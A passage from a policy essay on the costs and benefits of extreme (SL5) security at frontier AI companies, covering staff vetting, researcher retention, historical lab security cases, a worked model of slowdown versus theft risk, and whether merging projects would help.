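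Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted people. Those who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous biological or hacking abilities would also face questions about their contacts abroad. The ITAR already contains a suitable list, which the State Department wrote for foreign companies that receive American military technology. It covers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests someone might pass technology on. The few people who could move the weights or turn off a model's safeguards would face the strictest checks, similar to those for a security clearance. The private tiers in the draft SL5 standard also make checks stricter for people with more sensitive access.

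Under such a plan, a Chinese researcher who makes training more efficient could keep her job and her access to most models. The company would leave her out of weapons tests and wouldn't let her copy model weights. It would also record her and her colleagues' prompts and the models' outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that isn't in any file, and a log of opened files would miss it.

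These checks still affect some nationalities more than others. Someone who grew up in China will have family there, call them often and visit when she can, so a question about "continuing contact" will flag her much more often than a colleague from Ohio. A good reviewer can tell a weekly call to a grandmother from a secret consulting contract, but a cautious one who expects blame for missing a spy and none for losing a recruit may reject applicants with either.

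A control plan also can't override a government order. The June order required a licence for any foreign person, so even a foreign employee who had passed the strictest vetting would have lost access. But a company that already has a plan might persuade officials sooner that exempting its staff is safe.

### California law and government help

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act complicates these checks. An employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone must tell them in writing what the investigation covers, get their written permission and let them ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

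He has a point, because a spy who reads the report learns what the investigators know and can warn her handlers. But an innocent candidate who reads it can correct mistakes. Many people share the same Chinese name, especially when it is written in the Latin alphabet, so an investigator could easily attribute one person's military research to another. A candidate who can't see the report may never find out why she didn't get the job.

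Just Security suggests two ways around the problem. Congress could override the state's procedures only for a small number of sensitive AI jobs. Or the government could do the sensitive part of the vetting itself, keep the evidence and give the company only a recommendation.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued a week before the order to Anthropic, would allow the second approach. It sets a deadline of early October 2026 for the government's partnerships with AI companies, but says only that these "may include" help with vetting staff. Agencies could comply by sharing warnings about hackers, without vetting any researchers. The memorandum also makes its instructions subject to available funding and gives companies no right to insist on help.

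If the government offers vetting, it will have to decide how much to tell rejected researchers. People who fail a security clearance usually receive written reasons, as far as secrecy permits, and can appeal. If the government only made a recommendation to the employer, the researcher might get neither reasons nor an appeal. The company would be reluctant to overrule the recommendation. A foreign researcher who lost her job because of it might have only about 60 days to find another visa sponsor or leave the country.

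## Would researchers refuse to join, or leave?

Researchers who are eligible for the most secure AI project can still turn it down, and people with the skills to work at a frontier company usually have other offers. Those already inside can resign if the rules get too unpleasant. Nobody appears to have offered AI researchers jobs under SL5 conditions and counted the refusals. The closest evidence comes from other scientists and technology workers, and most of it concerns one restriction at a time.

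### What people would give up

| Restriction | What would change at a frontier company | Who would probably mind most |
|---|---|---|
| No publishing | Little for work on core methods, which companies already keep quiet | People who may want to return to a university |
| No remote work | A lot for anyone who now spends some days at home | Parents, people with long commutes |
| Limits on travel and relationships | Almost everything, since few private employers ask about either | People with family or partners abroad |
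| Constant monitoring | More of what company laptops already do | People who value privacy or have clashed with managers |
| A remote site | Everything, unless the company builds secure offices in cities | People whose partners have careers |
| Service to a government or military | Depends on who commands the project | People who object to weapons work or distrust the government |

A company can avoid some of these drawbacks, for example by building secure offices in cities so that staff don't have to move to the desert. Remote work is harder to keep under the draft SL5 standard. Anthropic's job adverts have asked staff to spend at least a quarter of their time in an office, and OpenAI's have typically asked for three days a week, so many of their researchers would lose remote work they have now.

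The total loss depends on how much the groups objecting to each restriction overlap. If each of the six restrictions puts off 5 per cent of otherwise willing candidates, the company loses 5 per cent of them when the same people object to all six, and 30 per cent when nobody objects to more than one.

### The price of not publishing

Economists can estimate how much workers value a freedom by how much pay they give up for it. Comparing salaries across scientists is misleading, because the strongest scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing job offers made to the same person.

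A survey covered biologists with doctorates who were looking for permanent research jobs in 1998 and 1999. Sixty-six of them had more than one research offer, for a total of 166 offers. Permission to publish made almost no difference to salary when offers were compared across different people. But among offers to the same person, employers who allowed publication offered about 25 per cent less, or about $15,000 a year at the average salary of a little over $60,000.

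This estimate is uncertain because it depends on roughly a dozen job offers that didn't allow publication. Stern could use only 123 offers for the salary analysis, and more than nine in ten jobs allowed publication. When he left out academic jobs, the pay gap shrank and was only marginally significant.

In an analysis he called preliminary, Stern also found that the scientists whom employers valued most were more likely to accept a job that let them publish (a correlation of 0.24). If AI researchers behave the same way, a company that bans publication will lose a larger share of its strongest candidates than of its weaker ones.

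Many people at frontier companies already work on methods their employers don't publish, so a full ban on publishing would change less for them than for those who still publish regularly, including many who work on safety and interpretability. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that milder restrictions at Google DeepMind had contributed to some departures. According to the newspaper, DeepMind had made its reviews stricter and become slower to release papers that might help competitors. A former researcher told the newspaper that being unable to publish ruins a research career. DeepMind's motive was commercial, but a ban imposed for security would affect researchers' careers in the same way.

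### Can the company pay people to accept it?

A newer study of remote work, *Home Sweet Home* (Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia, 2025), examined how American technology workers chose between real job offers. On average, they would take 25 per cent less pay for a job they could do partly or fully from home. This is three to five times what earlier studies had found, so it may be too high.

Suppose both figures held for AI researchers. A company would have to divide their pay by 0.75 to make up for the loss of publishing, and by 0.75 again for the loss of remote work, which would raise it to about 1.78 times its previous level. For 300 researchers on $1 million each, the extra cost would be about $233 million a year, or a little over 2 per cent of the price of a $10 billion cluster. A frontier company could pay that, and could probably also pay researchers extra to accept limits on travel.

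These are averages, though, and individuals would range from people who accept the rules without extra pay to people who refuse them at any salary. If 290 of the 300 researchers take the money and ten leave, the company keeps 97 per cent of them, but the ten might include the person who designed its training method.

Extra pay also matters less to people who are already rich. Some frontier researchers own shares worth many times their salary, and won't need the job once they can sell those shares. Someone with $50 million may care more about being able to visit her sister without asking the security office than about earning another million.

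In June 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Several well-known OpenAI researchers joined Meta over the following weeks. Very high pay evidently persuades some researchers to change employers and not others, even when neither employer has anything like SL5.

The cost of keeping researchers also depends on whether rivals have the same rules. If only one company has strict rules, an unhappy researcher can do much the same job at a rival without them. If every company with enough chips to train a frontier model adopts the rules, she can escape them only by working somewhere without that many chips.

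### Los Alamos after the Wen Ho Lee case

In 1999 Los Alamos fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born weapons scientist suspected of spying for China. He later spent nine months in solitary confinement, but prosecutors never charged him with espionage and dropped all but one of 59 charges. The Department of Energy meanwhile tightened security across its laboratories, including some that did no classified work.

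The most specific account of how this affected recruiting is in *Report on Foreign National Involvement at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Wilhelmy, 1999), which sets out the case made by the Los Alamos Fellows, a group of the laboratory's senior scientists. In February 1999 the laboratory chose its top five candidates for a prestigious fellowship, all of them foreign nationals. Three of them, from Russia, China and India, declined. These three included the top two candidates, who told their sponsors they had declined because of the situation at the laboratory.

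Five candidates are too few to give a refusal rate, and the Fellows didn't say how many declined in a normal year. They were also arguing against limits on foreign staff, so they had a reason to choose striking cases. Still, two of the five stayed away from jobs that involved only unclassified research, as all jobs for foreign nationals at Los Alamos did. They would have kept most of their freedom to publish and would never have entered a compartment.

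Los Alamos caused some of its losses directly. The Christian Science Monitor's *After spy charges, foreigners feel unwelcome at labs* reports that Joe Thompson, a physicist there, lost a foreign colleague who no longer felt comfortable at the laboratory. He also had to withdraw an offer to a postdoctoral candidate he had been trying to recruit for almost a year. Wilhelmy adds that some of the best mentors stopped recruiting foreign postdocs because nobody could tell them whether the postdocs would be allowed to stay.

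American citizens stayed away too. Salon's *Secret costs* (2000) cites a New York Times report that fewer Asian and Asian-American scientists were applying to Los Alamos and accepting jobs there. Two academic groups called for a boycott of the weapons laboratories. CBS News' *Wen Ho Lee Backlash At Weapons Labs* reports that Richard Mah, a Los Alamos manager, said the boycott had badly hurt hiring of Asian-Americans. The laboratories then offered to change how they hired and promoted people, and the boycott's leader was ready to call it off in return. He wanted fair treatment and better research opportunities, which a laboratory can provide without loosening its security.

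Bill Richardson, the energy secretary, worried that regular polygraph tests and other restrictions would put off young scientists. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that in June 1999 he knew of one senior Chinese-American scientist who had quit Los Alamos because of the atmosphere. The Fellows wrote that several foreign postdocs and staff had taken jobs elsewhere. None of these sources gives a departure rate.

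Richardson also set up the Commission on Science and Security, led by John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, to examine the conflict between the two. In its 2002 report, the commission found that collaboration between scientists and security staff had been "badly damaged" and that the department's policies endangered both its secrets and its research. It recommended using polygraphs mainly in investigations and only sparingly to screen staff. For *Security imperils research at govt. labs*, Bourge (2002) spoke to unnamed scientists at two laboratories, who said the new procedures had hampered recruiting, especially from abroad. The physicist David Albright told him that scientists had become unwilling to take classified work unless they could also do open research, which did more for their careers.

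By contrast, Hamre's own article, *Science and Security at Risk* in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that foreign students rose from 16 per cent of total staff at the department's unclassified laboratories in 1996 to 19 per cent in 2000. The share could have dipped in 1999, and the weapons laboratories may have done worse. But foreign scientists did not abandon the department's laboratories as a whole.

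### Thinking about leaving, and leaving

The China Initiative, which the US Justice Department began in 2018 to fight economic espionage, frightened many more scientists than the Lee case did. For *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Sixty-one per cent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent said they would now avoid applying for them.

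The respondents weren't a random sample, and people who felt threatened probably had more reason to answer. Also, many people who think about leaving never do.

Xie and colleagues found a steady increase in return migration, based on the affiliations listed on more than 200 million scientific papers. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, summarising their study, says departures rose by 75 per cent after 2018 and two-thirds of those who left went to China, though most China-born scientists still intended to stay. Departures could still be rare after such an increase. For example, if two in 100 scientists had been leaving each year, 3.5 in 100 would leave afterwards, far fewer than the 61 in 100 who had thought about leaving.

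AI researchers seem to have stayed as well. Of the 100 or so Chinese-origin researchers whom the Carnegie Endowment counted at American institutions in 2019, 87 per cent were still in the country in 2025, according to Defense News. On average, a little over 2 per cent left each year. But researchers can stay in America without working for a strict employer, so this doesn't measure how many would accept SL5.

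A company with strict security may lose more people because they never apply than because they resign. Someone with a house, a team and children at school gives up a lot by leaving, while a student choosing a first job has little to give up. About 30 per cent of China-educated authors at NeurIPS were in China in 2019, and 68 per cent in 2025, according to an Economist tally in the same article. Better jobs in China and American visa rules may explain much of that change, but it is consistent with companies losing researchers who never apply.

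People who stay may also avoid anything that could get them into trouble, a loss that an AI company would miss if it counted only resignations. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examines the effects of investigations by the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of America's medical research. After the investigations, scientists who had previously worked with colleagues in China produced less in the life sciences, and their publications had less impact. In 12 interviews, most scientists were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Wilhelmy describes foreign staff at Los Alamos who thought it better to do nothing than to touch a subject someone might call sensitive.

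### Working for a government or an army

Some researchers would object more to the employer than to the security rules. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) surveyed 160 American AI professionals for CSET and found that most were positive or neutral about working on projects funded by the Defense Department, while about a quarter were negative.

Researchers' objections depend heavily on the type of military work. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine learning researchers in 2019 for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Fifty-eight per cent strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, but 6 per cent strongly opposed work on military logistics. Both surveys are several years old and measured attitudes to military work, not to the security that comes with it. They suggest that a government project to protect a general-purpose model would put off fewer people than one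 to build weapons, if staff believed the model would not be used in weapons.

Here too, far more people object than resign. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen reportedly quit. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract, so most of the objectors never had to decide whether to leave.

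The scientists who founded Los Alamos had to decide whether to join a military laboratory, because General Groves and Oppenheimer at first planned to make them army officers. Two leading physicists, Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, objected strongly. Bacher joined only after writing that his acceptance would count as his resignation on the day the laboratory became military. The army never carried out the plan. The same scientists accepted a fence, censored mail and a secret address, so some of them seem to have minded military command more than the loss of privacy.

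A company's politics, as well as its security measures, can lead researchers to leave. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025. He wrote that about 40 per cent of his reason for leaving was that he disagreed with Anthropic's statements about China, which the company had described as an adversary.

There seems to be no public case of a researcher resigning from an AI company over compartments, monitoring or travel rules, including at OpenAI after it introduced its "tents". That is mildly reassuring, but people don't always say why they leave, and no company has yet imposed the full set of restrictions.

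### Why people accept strict rules

Intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories have recruited good mathematicians and physicists for decades, often for less than industry pays. Many of them want to serve their country or like problems they can't work on anywhere else. Fear of a German bomb was a powerful reason to join wartime Los Alamos, but people had other reasons to stay. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had no serious bomb programme, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left, and almost all his colleagues carried on.

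An SL5 project would also have attractions. If the company keeps its best model behind the air gap, people will have to join the project to use that model or to influence how safely the company builds the next one. Researchers will find it easier to join if their closest collaborators already have, though the same loyalty could lead the whole group to leave for a rival.

Managers can also explain the rules better. John Sarrao of SLAC, a national laboratory in California, said at a workshop that it helps to tell researchers that security protects their work and ensures they get credit for it, according to the National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone* (2025). This argument would be less persuasive at a company that bans publication, because outsiders would not know who did the work. The company could promise to release papers after two years, when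 most of the methods will be out of date. It could also let people spend part of their time on open research, as Albright's scientists wanted, although they may find it hard to keep secret methods out of that research.

### Could automation replace the people who refuse?

If AI systems do most of the research, a company needs fewer people to accept the security rules. Anthropic's own figures suggest this is starting to happen. The company said that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026. In September it reported that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

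Even if Claude does lead 26 per cent of the work, companies would still have a recruiting problem. If that work needed no people, a company with 300 researchers could do the same research with 222. But it might prefer to keep all 300 and do more research, especially in a race.

Even with recent automation, the researchers who are hardest to replace seem to be those who can tell whether a result is any good, and they probably have the most offers from elsewhere. OpenAI said in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human help. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*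 (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports a small independent test in which AI agents worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, close to when the SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to be ready for SL5. If both happen on time, a company might need only 20 people inside instead of 300. The $233 million in the earlier example would then pay each of them about $12 million extra a year, and the company could choose people who don't mind the rules.

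But a company with few researchers would find each one much harder to lose. If 5 per cent leave in an average year, a company with 300 researchers loses 15, most of whom have a colleague who knows roughly what they knew. A company with 20 loses one, who may be the only person in her compartment able to tell when the AI systems are wrong. She could use this as leverage when negotiating her pay or objecting to a travel ban, and a foreign spy could work out how important she was. The company could train a deputy for each of the 20, but it would then have to recruit 40 people and trust all of them with its secrets.

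## When is slower research worth the protection?

Waiting for signatures, sealing off compartments and losing recruits all slow a project down. In return, a rival is less likely to get everything the project has built in a single theft. Whether this protection is worth the delay depends mostly on how much time the project would lose, how likely a theft is, and how far behind the rival would otherwise be. Nobody has good figures for any of these, so the example below uses invented numbers to show how they combine.

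### A worked example

Suppose an American project needs 24 months to build an AI system that can do research by itself, and a foreign rival needs 36. If the rival steals the project's model and methods late in the work, the American lead shrinks from 12 months to two.

If the chance of such a theft is 60 per cent without strong security, the project has a 40 per cent chance of a 12-month lead and a 60 per cent chance of a two-month lead. Its expected lead is then six months.

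Strong security cuts the chance of theft to 10 per cent but slows the work. If the work takes 20 per cent longer, the project finishes after 28.8 months and is 7.2 months ahead unless there is a theft. Its expected lead is about 6.7 months, slightly more than without the extra security. If the work takes 25 per cent longer, the expected lead is only 5.6 months, which is less than without the extra security. The two options give the same expected lead when the slowdown is about 23 per cent.

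The same calculation works for other numbers:

break-even slowdown = (p − q) × (L − s) ÷ ((1 − q) × T)

Here p is the chance of theft without strong security, and q is the chance with it. L is the lead with no theft and no slowdown, s is the lead after a theft, and T is the project's normal length. In the example, the formula gives 0.5 × 10 ÷ (0.9 × 24), or 0.23.

*Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay in Situational Awareness by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the best-known argument for accepting the slowdown. He writes that America is better off working at 90 per cent of its speed and keeping the resulting advantage over China than working at full speed and having China immediately steal everything. That comparison assumes theft is certain and total, but his conclusion can hold without that assumption. In the example, a 10 per cent slowdown is worthwhile as long as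 the chance of theft without strong security is above about 32 per cent.

### What changes the answer

Each row of this table changes one number in the example and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Expected lead without strong security | Break-even slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 months | 23% |
| Theft risk without strong security is 30% | 9.0 months | 9% |
| Theft risk without strong security is 90% | 3.0 months | 37% |
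| Strong security leaves a 30% theft risk | 6.0 months | 18% |
| Rival needs 30 months | 3.6 months | 9% |
| Rival needs 48 months | 10.8 months | 51% |
| A theft leaves a six-month lead | 8.4 months | 14% |
| A theft leaves no lead | 4.8 months | 28% |

The evidence on theft risk is thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed public case of anyone stealing model weights as of December 2025. That is only mildly reassuring, because a competent spy service would try to keep a theft secret and had less reason to steal earlier, weaker models. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of how AI might develop, describes an anonymous poll at a workshop of security professionals. The poll showed strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, but people who attend such workshops probably worry about theft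 more than most of their colleagues.

Most estimates put the rival less than the example's 12 months behind. Dean put the American lead over China at about six months. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece written after DeepSeek's success, cites experts who put it at seven to ten months. If the rival would finish eight months behind, the break-even slowdown is about 14 per cent.

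The damage from a theft depends heavily on when it happens. The rival in the example works two-thirds as fast as the project. If it steals everything in month 20, when a sixth of the work remains, it needs six more months and the project needs four, which gives the project the two-month lead. If the rival steals everything in month 12, it needs 18 more months and the project needs 12, so the lead is six months.

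This assumes that the stolen material doesn't make the rival work faster. New training methods might, so an early theft of methods could be worse than a late theft of weights. The weights alone may be less useful. Google expects in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that AI will speed up research through systems of models built into a company's way of working, which a thief would have to recreate. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) estimates much greater damage, saying that stolen weights could erase "potentially years" of technological advantage.

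The risk of theft may depend on what the attacker knows about the defences. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who commits to a level of testing and repair, and an attacker who sees this and then decides how hard to look for a way in. Some attacks are possible but not worth the effort, because the defender would probably find the flaw first or repair it soon after the break-in. Strong security could therefore discourage some attackers from trying. But a state willing to spend $1 billion is harder to discourage than a criminal, and it might choose a less protected company instead.

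### What the calculation leaves out

The example counts only the months of lead one competitor has over another. A theft can also hurt people outside the race, since a thief can remove a model's safeguards and pass it on to terrorists or criminals. If this harm counted as much as losing six months of lead, the break-even slowdown would rise from 23 to 37 per cent. It is also a reason to protect a model when the rival is so close that it would gain little from stealing the model.

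The calculation also leaves out sabotage. Suppose that without strong security there is a 20 per cent chance of an attack that delays the project by six months, and that strong security prevents it. The expected lead without security then falls by 1.2 months, and the break-even slowdown rises to about 29 per cent.

The calculation also treats every month of lead as equally valuable, which is probably wrong if the project wants the time for safety work. At a 25 per cent slowdown, strong security reduces the expected lead from 6.0 to 5.6 months, but it raises the chance of being at least six months ahead from 40 to 90 per cent. A project that needs six months to test its system should therefore accept the slowdown, but one that needs ten months should not, because the slowdown would prevent it from finishing ten months ahead even if there were no theft.

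Aschenbrenner expects a lead of one or two years to leave a reasonable margin for safety, and a lead of one or two months to leave none. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also values a longer American lead because it allows more time to manage risks and gives the United States more influence in negotiations. But the extra time helps only if the leading project uses it for these purposes and not just to build the next model. It is also worth less if, as Kokotajlo fears, secrecy leaves too few people to notice problems.

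### Why companies may choose too little security

Even if strong security is worth its cost to society, a company may not want to pay for it. Suppose a theft would cost the company $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion, and strong security cuts the chance of theft from 60 to 10 per cent. On average, strong security saves the company $5 billion and everyone else $45 billion. If the slowdown costs the company $8 billion in sales, the company will lose money by doing what is best overall.

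Competition makes this trade-off worse. Suppose two American companies have equally good models, each with a 60 per cent chance of theft, and the thefts are independent. The chance that a foreign rival steals at least one model is 84 per cent. If one company adopts strong security, the chance falls only to 64 per cent, and that company finishes almost five months after its competitor. If both adopt it, the chance falls to 19 per cent and neither falls behind the other.

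The companies describe the problem similarly. Google DeepMind (2025) called security a "collective-action problem", in which one developer's measures are worth much less if others don't adopt them. Google's 2026 framework recommends RAND's security level 4 for a model that can fully automate AI research, but says the whole field must adopt it. For models that greatly help with cyberattacks, it recommends a strengthened level 2, because society can adapt and higher levels probably wouldn't be worth their "costs to innovation".

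Anthropic changed its approach in February 2026. It explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had hoped its earlier thresholds would also prompt other developers and governments to act. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do anyway from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security of roughly level 4 is among the industry-wide measures, which Anthropic writes that it can't commit to on its own. Neither company's policy requires level 5 for automated research.

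Matching competitors can keep security low or raise it. Google may accept a level of security as adequate if it equals or exceeds what others apply to similar models. If every company did this, they could all stay at a low level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic has promised to match a competitor's protections when they are more effective and cost about the same, so one company's improvement could spread to others. But this promise wouldn't cover SL5, because SL5 would cost far more than current security.

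A government could require the same security from every company or pay for part of it. Thiergart suggests giving cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules to companies that reach a certain security level. A common rule would still be harder on small companies. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, mentions a concern that a frontier startup with 30 employees might have to stop its research and put everyone to work on security. A common rule also wouldn't stop the foreign rival from gaining on American companies while they all slow down.

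### The case that locks buy little

The rival also makes progress without theft, by making its own discoveries, studying published models, training on other models' answers and hiring people from competitors. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) observed that, as frontier companies published less, better methods spread mainly through employees who changed companies. Guarding the weights doesn't prevent this, and California law makes most agreements not to join a competitor unenforceable. If these routes alone let the rival in the example finish in 28 months, the break-even slowdown falls to about 5 per cent.

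Recent Chinese models give this argument some support. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model anyone can download, could match models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out long tasks on its own. But Anthropic had already released the newer Fable 5, and companies also have models they haven't released. The Cipher Brief argues that American security most needs to protect these unreleased models.

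Whether strong security is worth the lost research time depends partly on why Chinese models are so good. Security might lengthen the American lead considerably if Chinese developers benefit from leaked methods, but it would achieve little if they mostly rely on their own discoveries. Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that important breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has ended, and public evidence doesn't show whether he was right. A good Chinese model could result from either leaked methods or independent discoveries.

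The argument is strongest against a company that guards only its weights. A company at SL5 would also keep its best model away from customers, so competitors couldn't train on its answers, and it would limit how many people know its methods. Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of people at a company need the full details of a particular breakthrough. He points to trading firms that keep secrets someone could explain to a competitor in an hour. But those firms mostly hide their methods from other traders, while an AI company would face the world's best intelligence services. As Thiergart argues, sabotage would also remain a danger even if the rival had caught up.

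### Building early and switching on later

Nevo and the SL5 Task Force want companies and governments to start developing the chips, buildings and vetting systems for strong security now, because these take years. Companies would adopt the air gap and the other restrictions that slow research only when a model became important enough. Nevo calls this approach "optionality" and says that it doesn't in itself slow AI progress.

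The worked example shows how adopting strong security late can increase the expected lead. Suppose the project works normally for 16 months, then adopts strong security for the last eight months of work, which take ten months because of a 25 per cent slowdown. It finishes in month 26, instead of month 30 with strong security throughout. Suppose also a 30 per cent chance of theft before the switch, in month 12 on average, and a 10 per cent chance after it. The expected lead is about 7.6 months, compared with 6.0 months without strong security and 5.6 months with it from the start.

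The result depends on the risk of theft before the switch. If the chance of an early theft is 60 per cent, the expected lead falls to about six months, no better than never switching. A rival that knows a company plans to cut off its network also has a reason to steal before that happens. It might also plant something in the company's systems that stays inside the air gap and sabotages the work later.

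In Dean's scenario, China steals the leading American model in early 2027, and the government discovers the theft within a month and helps the company tighten its security. Even as a top priority, raising security for the weights from level 3 to level 5 takes about 12 months. Protecting the methods takes longer. The company has cut the number of people who know its latest methods from about 2,000 to 200, but Dean thinks at least one of them is probably still a spy or acting under pressure. The scenario is a forecast based partly on workshop polls, and it describes a company that hasn't prepared much.

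Preparation should make the switch to SL5 faster, but nobody has shown by how much. The draft SL5 standard sets a target of six months, while Lisa Thiergart's staff biography at the Institute for Security and Technology gives one to three months. Participants in one of Dean's polls thought reaching SL5 would probably take more than six months and need a very high level of government help. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests the research and development alone could take five years. Thiergart said in 2025 that the work was probably about three years late, though she still thought it could succeed.

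Waiting is also riskier for methods than for weights, because a company can invent an important training method years before it has a model worth protecting at SL5. Aschenbrenner therefore wants companies to protect methods well before they need the same protection for weights. Companies would have to introduce some compartments and staff checks, and accept some of the slowdown, long before the final switch.

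### Choosing the moment

A company that plans to switch to extreme security later needs to know when to do so, and existing safety policies base that decision on what a model can do. Painter, who directs policy at METR, said in early 2025 that it was getting harder to write tests difficult enough to show that a model lacked a dangerous ability. He suggested that companies might also have to track how much their own researchers use the models, or look at incident reports.

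Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how late a signal to switch to extreme security could come. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers for no more than about five times what they cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is a plausible reason. If a company waits until it observes this doubling and then takes six months to switch, the industry will make as much progress during the switch as it used to make in a year. A company could start switching at a lower level of automation, but it would risk slowing its research too soon.

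The company may also be unwilling to switch when the time comes. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Painter describes a similar exception in early proposals for these policies. A company could continue if it thought that others had already made the world dangerous and that stopping would make things worse, but it would have to tell the authorities and ask for government action.

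Each exception is reasonable for a single company, but several companies that are close together may all use it at once. They could avoid this by agreeing beforehand to switch together when an outside body decides they should, but they would have to give that body enough information about their unreleased models to decide.

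## Would one merged project be harder to steal from?

Companies that can't agree on when to switch to extreme security could avoid the problem by merging into one project, which would have one leadership to make the decision, one vetting office and one best model to guard. It is less clear that the merged project would be harder to steal from, because it would hold everything that several companies now hold separately.

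### What merging would save

Much of the cost of SL5, such as designing secure chips and investigating suppliers, is the same for a large project as for a small one. If four projects that each spend $30 billion a year, including $2 billion on these fixed costs, merged, they would pay the $2 billion once and save $6 billion a year. That is 5 per cent of their combined spending, which gives fierce rivals little reason to merge.

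Fixed costs could still reduce the number of projects by driving out the smaller ones. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue that rising costs point to fewer projects but not necessarily to one, because a second project can cover its costs as long as the market brings in more than twice what one project costs. If the market brings in $200 billion a year and each project costs $40 billion, five equal projects can break even. Spending another $10 billion each on security reduces that to four. Security would have to cost each project more than $60 billion a year before only one could survive. In practice fewer might survive, because competing companies cut their prices, which reduces the market's total revenue.

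Skilled security experts may be scarcer than money. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from Gladstone AI, an American firm that advises on AI and national security, Harris and Harris (2025) describe visiting a datacentre with former special forces soldiers, who quickly spotted serious weaknesses that the widely cited assessments had missed. If 40 such experts are available, four companies get ten each, while a merged project gets all 40. But the experts can also inspect four companies in turn, as auditors do. A merged project that kept all its sites would need nearly as many guards and escorts as before, because their number depends on how many sites and protected areas there are.

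A project needs some things that only the government can provide: clearances, classified warnings about foreign spies, and the classified standards for shielding equipment against leaked signals. Harris and Harris write that hostile states use more advanced techniques than AI companies and datacentre builders can know about. An official who has to brief, inspect and clear four companies has less time for each, which is a reason to prefer fewer companies. But American defence contractors depend on the same agencies, and several large ones remain even after decades of mergers.

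### Protection without a merger

Separate companies could get most of these savings by sharing.

| What a project needs | How separate companies could share it | What merging would add |
|---|---|---|
| Chips with security features | Buy the same design | Almost nothing |
| Checks on suppliers | Pool the results | Almost nothing |
| Buildings and guards | Rent space on one guarded campus | Savings from closing spare sites |
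| Vetting | Use one approved vetting service | Less competition for vetted staff |
| Classified warnings | Attend the same briefings | A little of the officials' time |
| Staff who know secret methods | They can't, without giving away the methods | Fewer teams duplicating work |

The government could make sharing easier by setting a single standard. Hadshar and Davidson think it could either provide strong security to several projects or require it of them, and that companies might bear the cost because they stand to make so much money. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin suggests a law requiring companies to secure their model weights against theft before training more powerful models, which he thinks both parties could support. Inspectors would need to be able to tell whether a company had succeeded, which is hard because the best thieves leave no trace.

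Sharing a campus could save more than sharing a standard. Nevo's government-owned buildings, for example, could house a separate enclave for each company's model weights. But a spy could reach every company through the guards, the landlord's engineers or the shared equipment. Recruiting the campus's head of security would make it easier to steal from all of them.

Better technology would also help projects that stay separate. Harris and Harris want the government to support, and perhaps subsidise, tools that make it easier to work in highly secure systems. Once such tools exist, each additional company can use them at little extra cost.

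Replying to a critic of the essay, Hadshar wrote that she expected the government could provide SL4, and maybe SL5, to between two and five projects. She gave no calculation, and she and Davidson acknowledge that they aren't security experts. Five would be enough for Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. If the government could protect only two, the other three would have to merge with a protected company, stop short of building the most dangerous models or carry on with weaker protection.

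The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Dean et al.) proposes almost the opposite of a secret national project. The world would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. With the research public, spies would have no algorithmic insights to steal. But a country that published its methods while its rivals kept racing would give them its lead, so the plan depends on an international agreement that the rivals follow.

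### Fewer targets, heavier attacks

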